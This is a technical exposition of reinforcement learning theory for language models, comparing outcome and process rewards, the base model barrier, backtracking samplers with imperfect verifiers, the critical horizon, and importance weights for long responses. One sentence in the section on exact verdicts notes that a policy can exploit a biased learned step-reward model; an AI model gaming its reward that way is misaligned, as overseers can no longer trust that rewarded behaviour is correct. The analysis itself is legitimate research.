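In this setting, each prompt x has exactly one correct response y*, a sequence of H tokens from a vocabulary of size k. The policy is an autoregressive linear model as in the previous section, with fixed features φ of length at most 1 and trainable weights w. The *margin condition* requires some weight vector of length 1 to give the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token. The same vector must do this for every prompt and at every position, but only when all earlier tokens are correct.

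When γ is small, the weights may have to store many unrelated facts. Suppose there are P prompts, and every position in every prompt has its own feature for each token. The ideal weight vector then divides its length evenly among PH entries, so γ² = 1/(PH), and 1/γ² is the number of tokens to learn separately. The hidden string is the case P = 1, so H = 100 gives γ = 0.1. If prompts share features, the margin can be larger, and learning about one prompt helps with others.

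The reward r is 1 for the correct response and 0 for any other. The basic policy-gradient update with step size η is

w ← w + η · r · ∇ log π_w(y | x).

Policy gradient updates the model only when the response is correct. A correct response must be y*, so each update is the same as a supervised training step on a labelled example (x, y*) that the learner has found. When every prompt comes with a label, about 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough for an error of ε, where the error is 1 minus the average probability of the correct response on a new prompt. This rate requires a step size that shrinks when the gradient is large, because a constant step size adds a factor of H.

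### Why a probability of α costs 1/α

In round t, let qₜ be the probability that the learner's exploration produces the correct response, and pₜ the probability that its current policy gives to that response. The proof compares the learner with the ideal weight vector multiplied by a number R. These scaled weights have a loss of at most Hk · exp(−Rγ) on any prompt, which is negligible once R is about log(HkT)/γ for T rounds. A standard result on gradient descent for convex losses says that the learner's total loss can exceed that of the scaled weights by at most about R². Up to constants and logarithms, it follows that

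∑ₜ qₜ · (1 − pₜ) ≤ 1/γ².

The right-hand side does not grow with the number of rounds. If exploration finds the correct response with probability at least α on every prompt, the average of 1 − pₜ over T rounds is at most 1/(αγ²T), so 1/(αγ²ε) rounds reduce it to ε. For α = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, that is 10,000 rounds. Figures like this omit the logarithms and constants in the proof, which are large, so they are useful only for comparison.

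The update omits the importance weight π_w(y | x)/q(y | x), which would make it an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward. For a long response, this weight is a product of H ratios. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that clipping the weight to the range from 1/ζ to ζ multiplies the number of rounds in their bound by ζ², so the bound is smallest at ζ = 1, which removes the weight. The learner can omit the weight because only one response per prompt is correct, and making that response more likely is right no matter how the learner found it.

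Many training runs explore only by sampling from the current policy. Then qₜ equals pₜ, and the inequality limits the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ). Each term is small when pₜ is near 0 as well as when it is near 1, so the guarantee is weaker. After a number of rounds polynomial in H, the policy is almost certain to answer correctly on a share of prompts at least about equal to the base model's average success rate. If that rate is 60 per cent, the guarantee covers at least about 60 per cent of prompts.

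### The likelihood quantile and the base model barrier

Base models do much better on some prompts than on others. The *likelihood quantile* LQ(ε) describes this spread. It is the largest α such that at most a share ε of prompts have π₀(y* | x) ≤ α. Suppose the base model gives the correct response y* a probability of 0.05 on 90 per cent of prompts and 2^−100 on the rest. Then LQ(0.05) is 2^−100, but LQ(0.2) is 0.05 because a learner that may fail on 20 per cent of prompts can ignore the hard ones.

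When each prompt has a single correct response y*, the density ratio between the data and the base model is 1/π₀(y* | x), so the coverage profile Cov_N is the share of prompts with π₀(y* | x) ≤ 1/N. The coverage profile gives the share of failures for a given number of draws. The likelihood quantile does the inverse, giving the number of draws for a given share of failures.

The first exploration algorithm retries whole responses:

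1. Draw a response from the current policy and request its score.
2. If it is wrong, draw another from a fixed mixture, which uses the base model half of the time and picks every token uniformly at random otherwise. Repeat until a response is correct or the learner has made m retries.
3. Update the weights if the last response was correct.

Here m is about 1/LQ(ε) or k^H, whichever is smaller. The learner needs (m + 1/ε)/γ² scores, up to logarithmic factors. The m/γ² term covers retries, which the learner makes only when the current policy is wrong, about 1/γ² times in total. The 1/(γ²ε) term is one score for each prompt. In the example with γ = 0.1, an error of 0.2 takes about 2,500 scores, compared with 10,000 with only one draw per prompt. For an error of 0.05, the number rises to about 10^32.

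Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this sudden increase the *base model barrier*. Training with outcome rewards can efficiently raise a success rate of 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. But on a prompt where the base model does no better than random guessing, training may have to search through all k^H responses.

### Retrying one token at a time

Now suppose the learner can request a verdict on any prefix. The verdict is 1 if all tokens so far match the correct response and 0 otherwise. The update then makes each token before the first mistake more likely, even if the full response is wrong.

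The *token-level likelihood quantile* is defined like LQ, but replaces π₀(y* | x) with the lowest probability the base model gives to any token of the correct response, given the correct tokens before it. For the 1,000-token solution from the first section, the lowest token probability is 0.9, while the whole solution has probability 10^−46. For a uniform base model, the token-level quantile is 1/k at any length, while LQ is k^−H.

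The second algorithm also starts with a full response from the current policy. If that response is wrong, it builds a new one from the prompt. At each position, it draws a token from the mixture and requests a verdict on the prefix. If the verdict is 0, it redraws only that token until it is right, then moves to the next position. Redrawing a single token this way requires resets.

The algorithm allows up to 2(log H + 1) · M draws per position, where M is the smaller of k and the reciprocal of the token-level quantile. The limit grows with log H because all H positions must succeed, so the chance of running out of draws at each one must be below about 1/H.

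| | Outcome reward | Exact process reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner retries | Whole responses | Single tokens |
| Worst-case number of queries, up to logarithms | (k^H + 1/ε)/γ² | (Hk + 1/ε)/γ² |
| Leading term for k = 10, H = 20 | 10^20 | 200 |
| Average draws to find the hidden string, k = 2, H = 100 | 2^100, or about 10^30 | 200 |

At a million queries per second, 10^20 queries would take about three million years. The figure of 200 for H = 20 omits the logarithmic factor. The algorithm allows about 80 draws per token, or 1,600 per response, but with a uniform base model it needs only ten per token on average.

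For the hidden string, the algorithm allows about 23 draws per token. The 2^100 draws in the other column include repetitions.

A real vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens or more, so k alone isn't a reassuring limit. A useful bound for language models also requires the base model to give every correct token a reasonable probability, which is a far weaker requirement than a reasonable probability for the whole response.

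### What the lower bounds rule out

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no optimiser or exploration method can avoid the exponential number of scores that outcome rewards require. Their lower bound covers any learner, even one that can query the base model freely, choose which responses to have scored and use unlimited computing time. For margins below 1/H, there are problems where every such learner needs at least about 1/(LQ(ε) · γ²) scores and 1/(γ²ε) prompts. The bound on scores leaves out logarithms of 1/LQ(ε), which matter when LQ(ε) is exponentially small. For a uniform base model, this bound is of order k^H/(Hγ²), up to a logarithm of 1/ε.

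The problem used in the proof has about 1/(4γ²H) hard prompts. Each has its own random correct response and its own features, so solving one gives no information about the others. The base model gives every response to these prompts the same probability, and the learner has to search for each correct response separately. Problems where hard prompts share features with easy ones can be less difficult, because training on the easy prompts may make correct responses to the hard ones more likely before the learner has found any of them.

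Another lower bound applies to learners that may request only one score per prompt. They need at least about 1/(LQ(ε) · γ²ε) scores, and the simple version of policy gradient matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

Better pre-training cannot always produce a base model with a moderate likelihood quantile from few labelled examples, even if the model's error is allowed to stay high. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case, with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, every method for training the linear model leaves LQ(ε) at k^−H or below. With somewhat more examples, supervised training with an adaptive step size already reaches an error of about ε without any reinforcement learning. In these worst cases, outcome rewards are therefore either impractical or hardly needed.

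In the proof, the correct response to each prompt repeats either token 1 or token 2 H times, and the features depend only on the prompt and the latest token. The training data gives no information about which response is correct for a prompt it doesn't include. The model's weights cannot make both responses likely, because the probabilities of tokens 1 and 2 multiply to at most 1/k². At least one of the two responses therefore has probability k^−H or less.

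A model that picks the first token at random and then copies it would give both responses probability 1/2, but the features in the proof make copying impossible. The theorem therefore rules out better ways of training the weights, but not better features. This is a serious limitation because pre-training a real network mostly means learning features.

### The experiments

In the main synthetic experiment, responses had 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and each correct token depended on the prompt and the token before it. The prompts were slightly noisy copies of 32 fixed points. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu first trained a linear base model on correct responses for 1,000 steps. They then ran policy gradient for 4,000 steps with either outcome or process rewards. Each step used 1,024 fresh prompts, with responses drawn from the current policy.

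For 4 of the 32 points, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12. With outcome rewards, none of these four improved, while points with a larger initial probability did. The test error levelled off, as one would expect, because failing on four of 32 equally common points gives an error of 12.5 per cent. With process rewards, the average probability of a correct response on the four points rose, and the test error kept falling.

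The number of samples explains the failure with outcome rewards. Training drew about 4 million responses, or 128,000 per point, so a response with probability 10^−12 would almost certainly never appear unless training on other points made it more likely. The experiment confirms that it did not, even though all points shared the same next-token rule.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the language model Qwen3-8B, which was post-trained for reasoning, with its base version, Qwen3-8B-Base. Each model wrote 64 responses to each of the 500 problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and they estimated the likelihood as the share of correct answers. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile when ε was large enough. Below some threshold for ε, the estimated quantile was zero for both models, which they interpret as a sign that post-training did not give the model abilities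 that the base model lacked.

This is weak evidence for the barrier. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem. The sampling settings also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. A quantile doesn't show which problems each model failed on, so the two models may have failed on different ones. Comparing two released models also can't separate the effect of outcome rewards from that of the rest of post-training.

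### Why outcome feedback can be both nearly as good and exponentially worse

Jia and colleagues proved that learning from total scores takes only polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, if the stored data already cover what good policies do. This is consistent with the gap between k^H and Hk because their theorem counts the trajectories needed to learn from such data, while Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count the queries needed to find a good response in the first place. If the base model is uniform and the states are full prefixes, Jia and colleagues' offline bound is exponential too.

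The online result of Chen, Jia and colleagues has a similar condition, bounded coverability. When it holds, their bound for outcome rewards is within about a factor of H of the bound for an existing algorithm that uses process rewards. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reconciles the results in the same way for a model in which an early step's effect on the outcome fades with every later step. The equivalence requires concentrability to be bounded, but in that model it grows exponentially with length.

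Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe their barrier as computational rather than statistical. This makes sense for a learner that has already fitted a reward model and must still search for a response that the model scores highly. But their proof bounds the number of queries, not the computing time. If the learner queries the true reward instead, it lacks information, so more computing power would not help.

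The table gives the approximate number of stored responses, scores or verdicts needed to identify the hidden string when H = 100. It shows which kinds of access avoid the need for an exponentially large number.

| | One score per response | Verdict on every prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Stored random responses | 2^100 | 2^99 |
| Responses chosen by the learner | 2^99 | 200 |

Judging whether each prefix is correct helps little unless the learner can also return to a correct prefix and try again, because a stored response provides no information after its first mistake.

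When the base model already covers the correct response, outcome scores can require less feedback than token-level verdicts. Suppose the model gives the correct 20-token response a probability of 0.1, spread evenly over the tokens. Sampling whole responses until the correct one appears then takes ten scores on average. Each token has a probability of about 0.89, so retrying token by token takes about 22 verdicts. Token-by-token retrying generates far fewer tokens, however, so the better choice depends on whether feedback or sampling takes more resources.

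### What an exact verdict presupposes

A reward model for single steps is usually a trained network, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased and that the policy can exploit them. The linear bound assumes that every verdict is right and that it shows whether the prefix belongs to the correct response, which most checkers cannot determine. A proof checker, for instance, can confirm that each line follows from the earlier ones, but a valid line may not help prove the theorem. For the hidden string, only someone who already knows the string could provide the verdicts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open when a learner could efficiently acquire an accurate process reward by itself.

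Most reasoning problems also have many correct responses. This helps with outcome rewards, because the relevant probability is then the base model's total success rate, but it makes it harder to define a correct prefix for process rewards. A prefix might count as correct if some correct response begins with it, but almost any prefix meets this condition if the model can later notice a mistake and start over. It would be more useful to estimate the model's probability of success from that prefix than to give a yes or no.

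The theory shows no advantage for policy gradient over the best supervised training on the same labelled data, even with exact verdicts and a unique correct response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu consider a special case where all tokens of the correct response are equally likely under any weights. In this case, supervised training with a constant step size needs about H/(γ²ε) labelled examples. If this training is followed by policy gradient with process rewards, 1/(γ²ε) examples and (H + 1/ε)/γ² verdicts are enough. But supervised training with an adaptive step size reaches the same error with the same number of examples and no verdicts.

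The verdicts are therefore most useful to a developer who has prompts but no correct responses to train on. With a uniform base model, it takes about Hk verdicts, up to a logarithmic factor, to replace one labelled response. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as open questions when binary rewards for final answers are enough, when richer supervision is necessary, and how best to combine the two.

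## Step checks that are inaccurate or far apart

With an exact verdict on every prefix, the number of queries grows only linearly with length. But such verdicts can be as hard to compute as the task itself. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the knapsack problem, which involves picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished selection is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every list. Telling whether a partial selection can still reach the total must also be hard, because anyone who could always do that quickly could build a full selection one number at a time without getting stuck.

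Developers instead train a network to judge partial responses, or have people check some of the steps. The network makes errors, and people leave other steps unchecked. Either problem can bring back the exponential dependence on response length.

### How a small relative error compounds

In the formula from the first section, the KL-regularised optimum picks token a after prefix s with probability proportional to π₀(a | s) · M(s followed by a). Here M(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of s. The same formula holds when the target is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, but M(s) is then the probability that the reference policy completes s correctly. In practice, a trained network estimates M(s) with a value V(s), usually fitted to the outcomes of sampled completions.

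*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which errors compound even though V is always within a factor of 1 + ε of M. The reference policy picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and a response is correct if it contains no c, so the target picks uniformly from a and b. If V is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is a, and exact otherwise, reweighting one token at a time favours a over b by that factor at every position. The all-a response becomes (1 + ε)^H times as likely as the all-b response, although the target makes them equally likely. For ε = 0.01 and H = 10,000, this ratio is about 10^43.

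Typical responses are affected much less. With the same numbers, the sampler writes 5,025 a's on average instead of 5,000, which is half a standard deviation too high, and the two distributions still overlap by about 80 per cent. With ε = 0.1, the average is 5,238, almost five standard deviations too high, and the distributions barely overlap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the distributions grows at least like ε√H until it levels off, so ε has to be well below 1/√H to keep them close.

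The sampler in this example still writes only correct responses. An estimate that lags behind by one token does more damage. In the hidden-string example with partial credit and β = 1/H, the optimum gets each token right with probability 0.73. If V(s) is the value that M had one token earlier, it is always within a factor of 2 of M(s), but it is the same for both candidates for the next token. The reweighting therefore has no effect, and the sampler gets only half of the tokens right, like the reference policy.

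Errors don't compound if V(s) always equals the average of V over the reference policy's next tokens. V is then the exact M for a slightly different score, so the token-level ratios telescope and the total error doesn't depend on H. A value function computed from a policy's own density ratios always has this property, but a network fitted by regression might not.

### Sampling with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm, VGB, that can also delete tokens. It starts with an empty response, and each round goes as follows.

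1. For every possible next token a, compute the weight π₀(a | s) · V(s followed by a), where s is the current prefix.
2. Give the option of deleting the last token the weight V(s). An empty prefix has nothing to delete, and a complete response allows only deletion.
3. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise add a token or delete the last one, choosing among the options in proportion to their weights.

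After T rounds, the algorithm returns the current text if it is complete and otherwise starts again. For complete responses, it uses the true score exp(r/β) instead of the estimate.

Errors in V no longer compound because the algorithm is a random walk on a tree of prefixes in which every link has a single weight for both directions. To find that weight, let π₀(s) be the probability that a response from the reference policy begins with s. Multiplying the weight for adding a to s by π₀(s) gives π₀(s followed by a) · V(s followed by a). Multiplying the weight for deleting that a by π₀(s followed by a) gives the same number. In the long run, the walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response y has only one link, with weight π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is proportional to π*(y). Errors at unfinished prefixes therefore affect how long the walk takes,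 but not how often it visits one complete response relative to another.

The guarantee requires V to be within a factor of 1 + ε of M at every unfinished prefix. After about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ) rounds, the distribution of complete responses is within δ of the target. A run ends on a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so one response takes about H³ rounds. A known modification reduces this to H². Each round requires either evaluating V for the whole vocabulary or rejection sampling. The computation needed for rejection sampling depends on the token-level coverage coefficient, and the sequence-level coefficient doesn't appear in any of these bounds.

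Even with a perfect V, the number of moves grows like H². The weights of all the next tokens then add up to V(s), the weight of deletion, so away from the two ends the walk is as likely to delete a token as to add one. Such a walk takes H² moves on average to get from 0 to H. For a hidden string of 100 tokens, that is 10,000 moves, whereas drawing tokens from left to right and redrawing the wrong ones takes 200 draws. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, it is 100 million moves. Backtracking is therefore worth the extra computation only if the verifier's errors would otherwise do serious damage.

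### Which kind of accuracy counts

The guarantee concerns relative error, but regression usually minimises absolute error. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the difference with what is in effect the full-string problem. In their example, V is 0 for all prefixes of up to 50 tokens and exact for longer ones. M is at most 2^−50 at the short prefixes, so the absolute error never exceeds 10^−15. Yet even with backtracking, a learner gets only zeros from the verifier until it guesses more than half of the string, which takes on the order of 2^50 attempts.

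A small average error can also be misleading if it is averaged over prefixes sampled from the reference policy, which may almost never generate the prefixes needed for the target. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the average relative error under the reference policy is 2^−H/2, but V contains no information about which response to generate.

Rohatgi and colleagues do prove a guarantee for average errors under the target policy. It requires the averages of V/M and M/V to be at most 1 + ε at every prefix length, and this version of the algorithm doesn't need the true outcome score. For all but a share δ of the target's responses, the density ratio between the target and the sampler is then at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ. This bound on the coverage profile grows linearly with H, and Best-of-N can turn the coverage into a high reward. But the constants and exponents are large. With H = 100,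 ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the ratio is 192,000, and the number of rounds is of order H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, or about 6 × 10^15. They have not tried to optimise the dependence on H.

### Experiments with trained verifiers

Before this theory existed, Botta and colleagues tested a simpler form of backtracking. When their verifier rejected a prefix, the sampler deleted the last few tokens, rewrote them with the model's most probable choices and continued, up to a fixed number of times. The verifier was a single linear layer on top of the model's hidden states and was about 93 per cent accurate. They tested the method on completing nested brackets, starting from prefixes where the model had previously made a mistake. Ordinary sampling completed 33 per cent correctly, and allowing up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised this to 92 per cent. On 10,000 new prefixes of an unusual kind, backtracking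 cut errors from 462 to 200.

CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, also wrote test cases for a Python function. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0 to 71.4 per cent, but the baseline's standard error was 4.2 points, so the gain may be noise.

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with token-by-token reweighting. They stopped each VGB walk at its first complete response, which saves time but means the theorem applies less directly. In tests on the task with tokens a, b and c, which used trained value networks and responses of 5 to 10 tokens, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than reweighting did, and its advantage grew with response length.

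Another task was designed so that only every fourth or fifth token revealed whether the preceding choices were right. The network learned to recognise a revealed mistake long before it could predict one. Between those two points in training, reweighting amounted to guessing at each decision and rarely got all eight to ten right, while VGB could go back after a mistake was revealed. VGB found correct responses faster, even when measured by running time. On the Python task, with a small Qwen model, VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, and was about equal on two other measures.

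VGB usually needed more computation than reweighting. The bracket task and the artificial tasks involved at most 50 tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether the quadratic cost would be acceptable for long reasoning traces.

### The critical horizon

Fitting V to final outcomes assumes that the outcomes carry information about early steps. Emadi calculates how many outcomes the fit requires if a step's effect fades over later steps.

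The calculation uses the χ² divergence between two distributions P and Q, which is the average of (P/Q − 1)² under Q, or equivalently the variance of the density ratio P/Q under Q. Δ² is the divergence between the distributions of the state just after step t when that step is sound and when it is flawed. Emadi assumes that every later step shrinks the divergence to at most η times its previous value, for some η below 1. After the remaining H − t steps, the divergence between the two distributions of the final outcome is therefore at most η^(H−t) · Δ².

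Telling two distributions apart reliably takes roughly 1/χ² samples. With n outcomes, the learner can therefore judge step t only if n · η^(H−t) · Δ² is at least about 1. Taking logarithms gives

H − t ≤ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

The right-hand side is the *critical horizon*. Emadi's main example is a chip factory with 50 production stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 tested wafers. Here nΔ² is 2,000 and the horizon is ln(2,000)/ln(1/0.85) = 7.60/0.1625, or about 47 steps, so the final test can't identify faults in the earliest stages. With η = 0.9, the horizon is 72 steps, so the final test may be enough.

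If a chain with two states, on track and off track, switches state with probability p at each step, then η is (1 − 2p)², so η = 0.85 corresponds to a p of about 0.04. Fading in this chain requires recovery as well as error. At each step, a flawed trace has about a 4 per cent chance of getting back on track, the same as a sound trace's chance of going wrong.

### Where to put the checks

With a check partway through, information about a step only has to reach the next check. The step at the start of the longest gap is the hardest to judge, so with m checks and the same η everywhere, even spacing is best. The longest gap is then H/(m + 1), rounded up. In the factory example, judging the first stage from the final test alone takes at least about 13,700 wafers at a total error rate of 0.1. A single check after stage 25 reduces this minimum to about 240.

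When some steps blur information more than others, Emadi measures distance by summing ln(1/η) over the steps and places each check as late as the sample budget allows. The checks are therefore closer together where the steps blur information most.

The gap between checks can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples. With η = 0.85 and 10,000 samples, a trace of 10,000 steps would need more than 200 checks. In general, a trace of H steps needs at least on the order of H/log H checks to keep the number of samples polynomial in H.

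The hidden string has a similar trade-off even with exact checks. Suppose a learner gets a verdict after every g tokens and can return to the last prefix that passed. It then has to guess all g tokens in a block at once, which takes 2^g draws on average for each of the H/g blocks.

| Tokens between checks (H = 100) | Average number of blocks drawn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 5 | 640 |
| 10 | 10,240 |
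| 20 | about 5 million |
| 100 | about 10^30 |

The computation needed grows exponentially with the gap between checks instead of the length of the whole response. A reference policy that already gives high probability to the correct tokens would allow longer gaps.

### Parallel rollouts and the GSM8K data

Sampling W continuations from each starting point provides more outcomes, but n is inside the logarithm, so doubling it extends the horizon by only ln 2/ln(1/η), or about four steps at η = 0.85. Correlation between continuations reduces the benefit. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, W continuations are equivalent to W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited number of continuations adds only about ten steps.

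Emadi measured this correlation at about 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 16 continuations per problem were worth about 2.2 independent ones, probably because some problems are easier than others. Emadi also notes that continuations drawn independently from one fixed prefix are uncorrelated given that prefix. The cap of 1/ρ therefore doesn't limit how precisely a developer can estimate the success rate from that prefix, although the logarithm still applies.

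A second GSM8K test automatically checked the arithmetic in each step of 50 reasoning chains. Eight chains had a wrong final answer even though at least 80 per cent of their steps passed, and in six of them every step passed. Emadi presents this as a reason to reward chains for being correct throughout instead of adding up step scores, but requiring every step to pass would still have accepted those six chains. The check couldn't detect errors in how a problem was set up, so the result mainly shows that the verifier was inaccurate.

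Neither test measured whether information about early steps fades in language model reasoning. Emadi tested for this fading only on artificial chains with ten states and a chosen η, where the divergence fell exactly as the formula predicts.

### Whether early errors fade in text

If the state is the full prefix, different responses never reach a common state, so η is 1 and the formula sets no limit. Emadi therefore groups texts by meaning, so that two wordings of the same equation count as one state. Emadi calls the condition that the next state depends only on the current one a modelling choice, because one can always split the groups further until it holds. But finer groups keep more responses with different pasts in separate states, which can push η back to 1.

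The exponential bound can weaken sharply if the grouping is only approximately right. Emadi allows the distribution of the next state to be off by a small amount δ at each step and calls the resulting penalty typically negligible. But for 50 steps and δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.1, while the fading signal is only about 0.005. By Emadi's formula, the guaranteed minimum number of outcomes then falls from over 10,000 to about eight. A faint trace of the early step could be enough to avoid the exponential bound.

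Suppose a sign error in step 3 carries through every later line. Traces with and without the error then never merge, and their success rates might be 0 and 60 per cent however many steps follow. A few dozen outcomes would be enough to detect the difference. If the model notices and repairs the error, the effect on the outcome fades and the error does little harm. At the critical horizon, the χ² divergence between the outcomes is about 1/n, so the success rates differ by at most 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for n = 10,000. Most errors that can't be identified from outcomes therefore hardly change the success rate. But a small change matters a great deal on a problem that the model almost never solves. A sound early step might raise the success rate there from zero to one in a billion, and detecting that difference is the coverage problem again.

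A learner can also use the text between the early step and the outcome. Emadi's definition of outcome supervision lets the learner see the whole trace, but the lower bound covers only tests that use the outcomes. Suppose the learner can tell the states in the two-state chain apart but doesn't know which is better. From a hundred traces of 50 steps, it can learn that the states rarely switch, and from the outcomes it can learn which final state succeeds. It can then infer which early state is better without exponentially many samples. Concentrability also stays small, because each state occurs in about half of the traces once the chain has mixed. For real reasoning text, the learner would first have to learn which prefixes share a state, a problem Emadi leaves to future work.

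## Reusing old samples when training on long responses

In the earlier sections, the sequence-level ratio mostly appears in bounds on how much data a learner needs. Software for reinforcement learning of language models can also compute this ratio for every response and multiply it into the gradient. It has a reason to do so because the responses in a training batch often come from a slightly different policy μ than the policy π that the developer is updating. As in off-policy evaluation, one can correct for this by weighting the reward of each response y to a prompt x by

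W = π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = ∏ₜ ρₜ, with ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / μ(yₜ | sₜ).

W is the importance weight of the response. The correction is exact on average if μ gives nonzero probability to every response that π can produce. But when responses are long, small differences between the policies can make a few weights so large that the other responses in the batch barely affect the estimate.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu could omit the weight because each prompt had only one correct response. In general, omitting it means estimating an average over responses from μ instead of π. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) explains that setting the weight to 1 removes the variance that large ratios cause, but adds a bias that grows with the difference between the policies.

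### Why the two policies differ

Generating long responses takes a lot of compute, so developers generate many at once and use them for several updates. If a batch contains eight mini-batches and the model changes after each one, the responses in the last mini-batch come from a model that is seven updates old. Asynchronous systems generate responses and train the model at the same time, so the model may be updated many times before it trains on a given response.

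The policies differ even if no update has taken place. Developers usually generate text with fast inference software such as vLLM and train with different software such as PyTorch FSDP. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of this *training-inference mismatch*. Inference software may store intermediate results at lower precision, and it adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The same weights therefore give slightly different token probabilities.

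Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. If two subnetworks have nearly the same score, a rounding error can change which one the model uses, which can greatly change a token's probability. In an example by Li and colleagues, a token has probability 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other, so this token alone changes W by a factor of about 900.

### How the variance grows with length

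Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normal with standard deviation s. Token ratios average to 1 under μ, which requires the logarithms to have mean −s²/2. The logarithm of W is a sum of H such terms, so it is normal with mean −s²H/2 and variance s²H. If X is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(2X) is exp(2m + 2v). The average of W² is therefore exp(−s²H + 2s²H) = exp(s²H), and subtracting the squared average of W, which is 1, gives

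Var(W) = exp(s²H) − 1.

With s = 0.02, the two policies typically differ by about 2 per cent in the probability of a token. Var(W) is then about 54 for a response of 10,000 tokens and about 360,000 for one of 32,000. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of responses by 1 + Var(W) to get the *effective sample size*. By this rule, 1,000 responses of 10,000 tokens are worth about 18 unweighted ones, and 1,000 responses of 32,000 tokens are worth less than one.

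The average of W² can grow exponentially with H even when the ratios aren't independent. At a given prefix, the average of ρₜ² under μ is 1 + χ², where χ² is the divergence from the previous section, taken between the two next-token distributions. If χ² is at least δ at every prefix, the average of W² is at least (1 + δ)^H, as we can show by averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on. For independent ratios, *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact variance of W as the product of the factors 1 + χ² over all positions, minus 1.

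Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured log W for 217,454 responses over a whole training run. Its standard deviation grew roughly like √H, as the normal model predicts, with s at about 0.03. For 10,000 tokens, the formula then gives W a variance of about 10,000. But they found that the average log W was close to zero, while under the normal model it would be about −4.6 at this length. The tails were also slightly heavier than a normal distribution's. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to real training runs.

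*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that weights for whole responses often grew exponentially in preliminary experiments, which made simple correction impractical. The paper instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which resamples partial responses during generation.

### How many samples a weighted average needs

A sample size based on the variance can be far larger than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly exp(KL(π ‖ μ)) samples are necessary and sufficient if log W stays close to its average under π. A typical response from π has a weight of about exp(KL), so it is rarer under μ by about that factor. The estimate becomes reliable once the sample is large enough to contain such responses. Even larger weights can dominate the variance but are too rare under either policy to affect the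 estimate much.

In the normal model, log W has mean +s²H/2 under π, so the KL divergence is s²H/2. The table uses s = 0.02.

| Response length H | Median weight under μ | Variance of W | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 54 | 7 |
| 32,000 | 0.002 | 360,000 | 600 |

The rule is approximate because log W varies under π, with a standard deviation of 2 at 10,000 tokens and 3.6 at 32,000. A value one standard deviation above the mean corresponds to about 55 samples at 10,000 tokens and about 22,000 at 32,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that the main term in the error bound falls as the inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The same paper shows that exp(KL) never exceeds 1 plus the variance of W, but can be finite even if that variance is infinite.

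Both estimates of the required sample size become impractically large once the policies differ substantially. Suppose μ picks every token of a 100-token hidden string at random, and π gets each token right with probability 0.9. This is equivalent to an example by Chatterjee and Diaconis with two binomial distributions. The KL rule gives about 10^16 samples, and the variance gives about 3 × 10^21. Importance weights can correct for a few updates, but not for the difference between a random policy and a good one.

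Chatterjee and Diaconis show that if π itself rarely succeeds, the relevant KL divergence for estimating its success rate to within a given percentage is the one between μ and π restricted to successful responses. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) extends this result with a simple necessary and sufficient condition.

With far fewer than exp(KL) samples, the observed average weight is also likely to be much lower than the true average of 1, because the large weights are missing. *Advantage Matching* (2026) plots the weights of whole trajectories between a model in training and its vLLM sampler, and takes the fact that their mean differs from 1 as evidence of a mismatch. But the mean over all possible responses would be 1 for any mismatch. The sample mean could differ from 1 because the sample missed rare large weights or happened to include one, or because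 the recorded probabilities differ from those the sampler used.

### One action per response or one per token

The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* compares two objectives. If the whole response is one action, the objective is

L_seq = average under μ of W · R(y),

where R(y) is the outcome reward. This equals the expected reward of π. If each token is a separate action, the objective is

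L_tok = average under μ of (∑ₜ ρₜ) · R(y).

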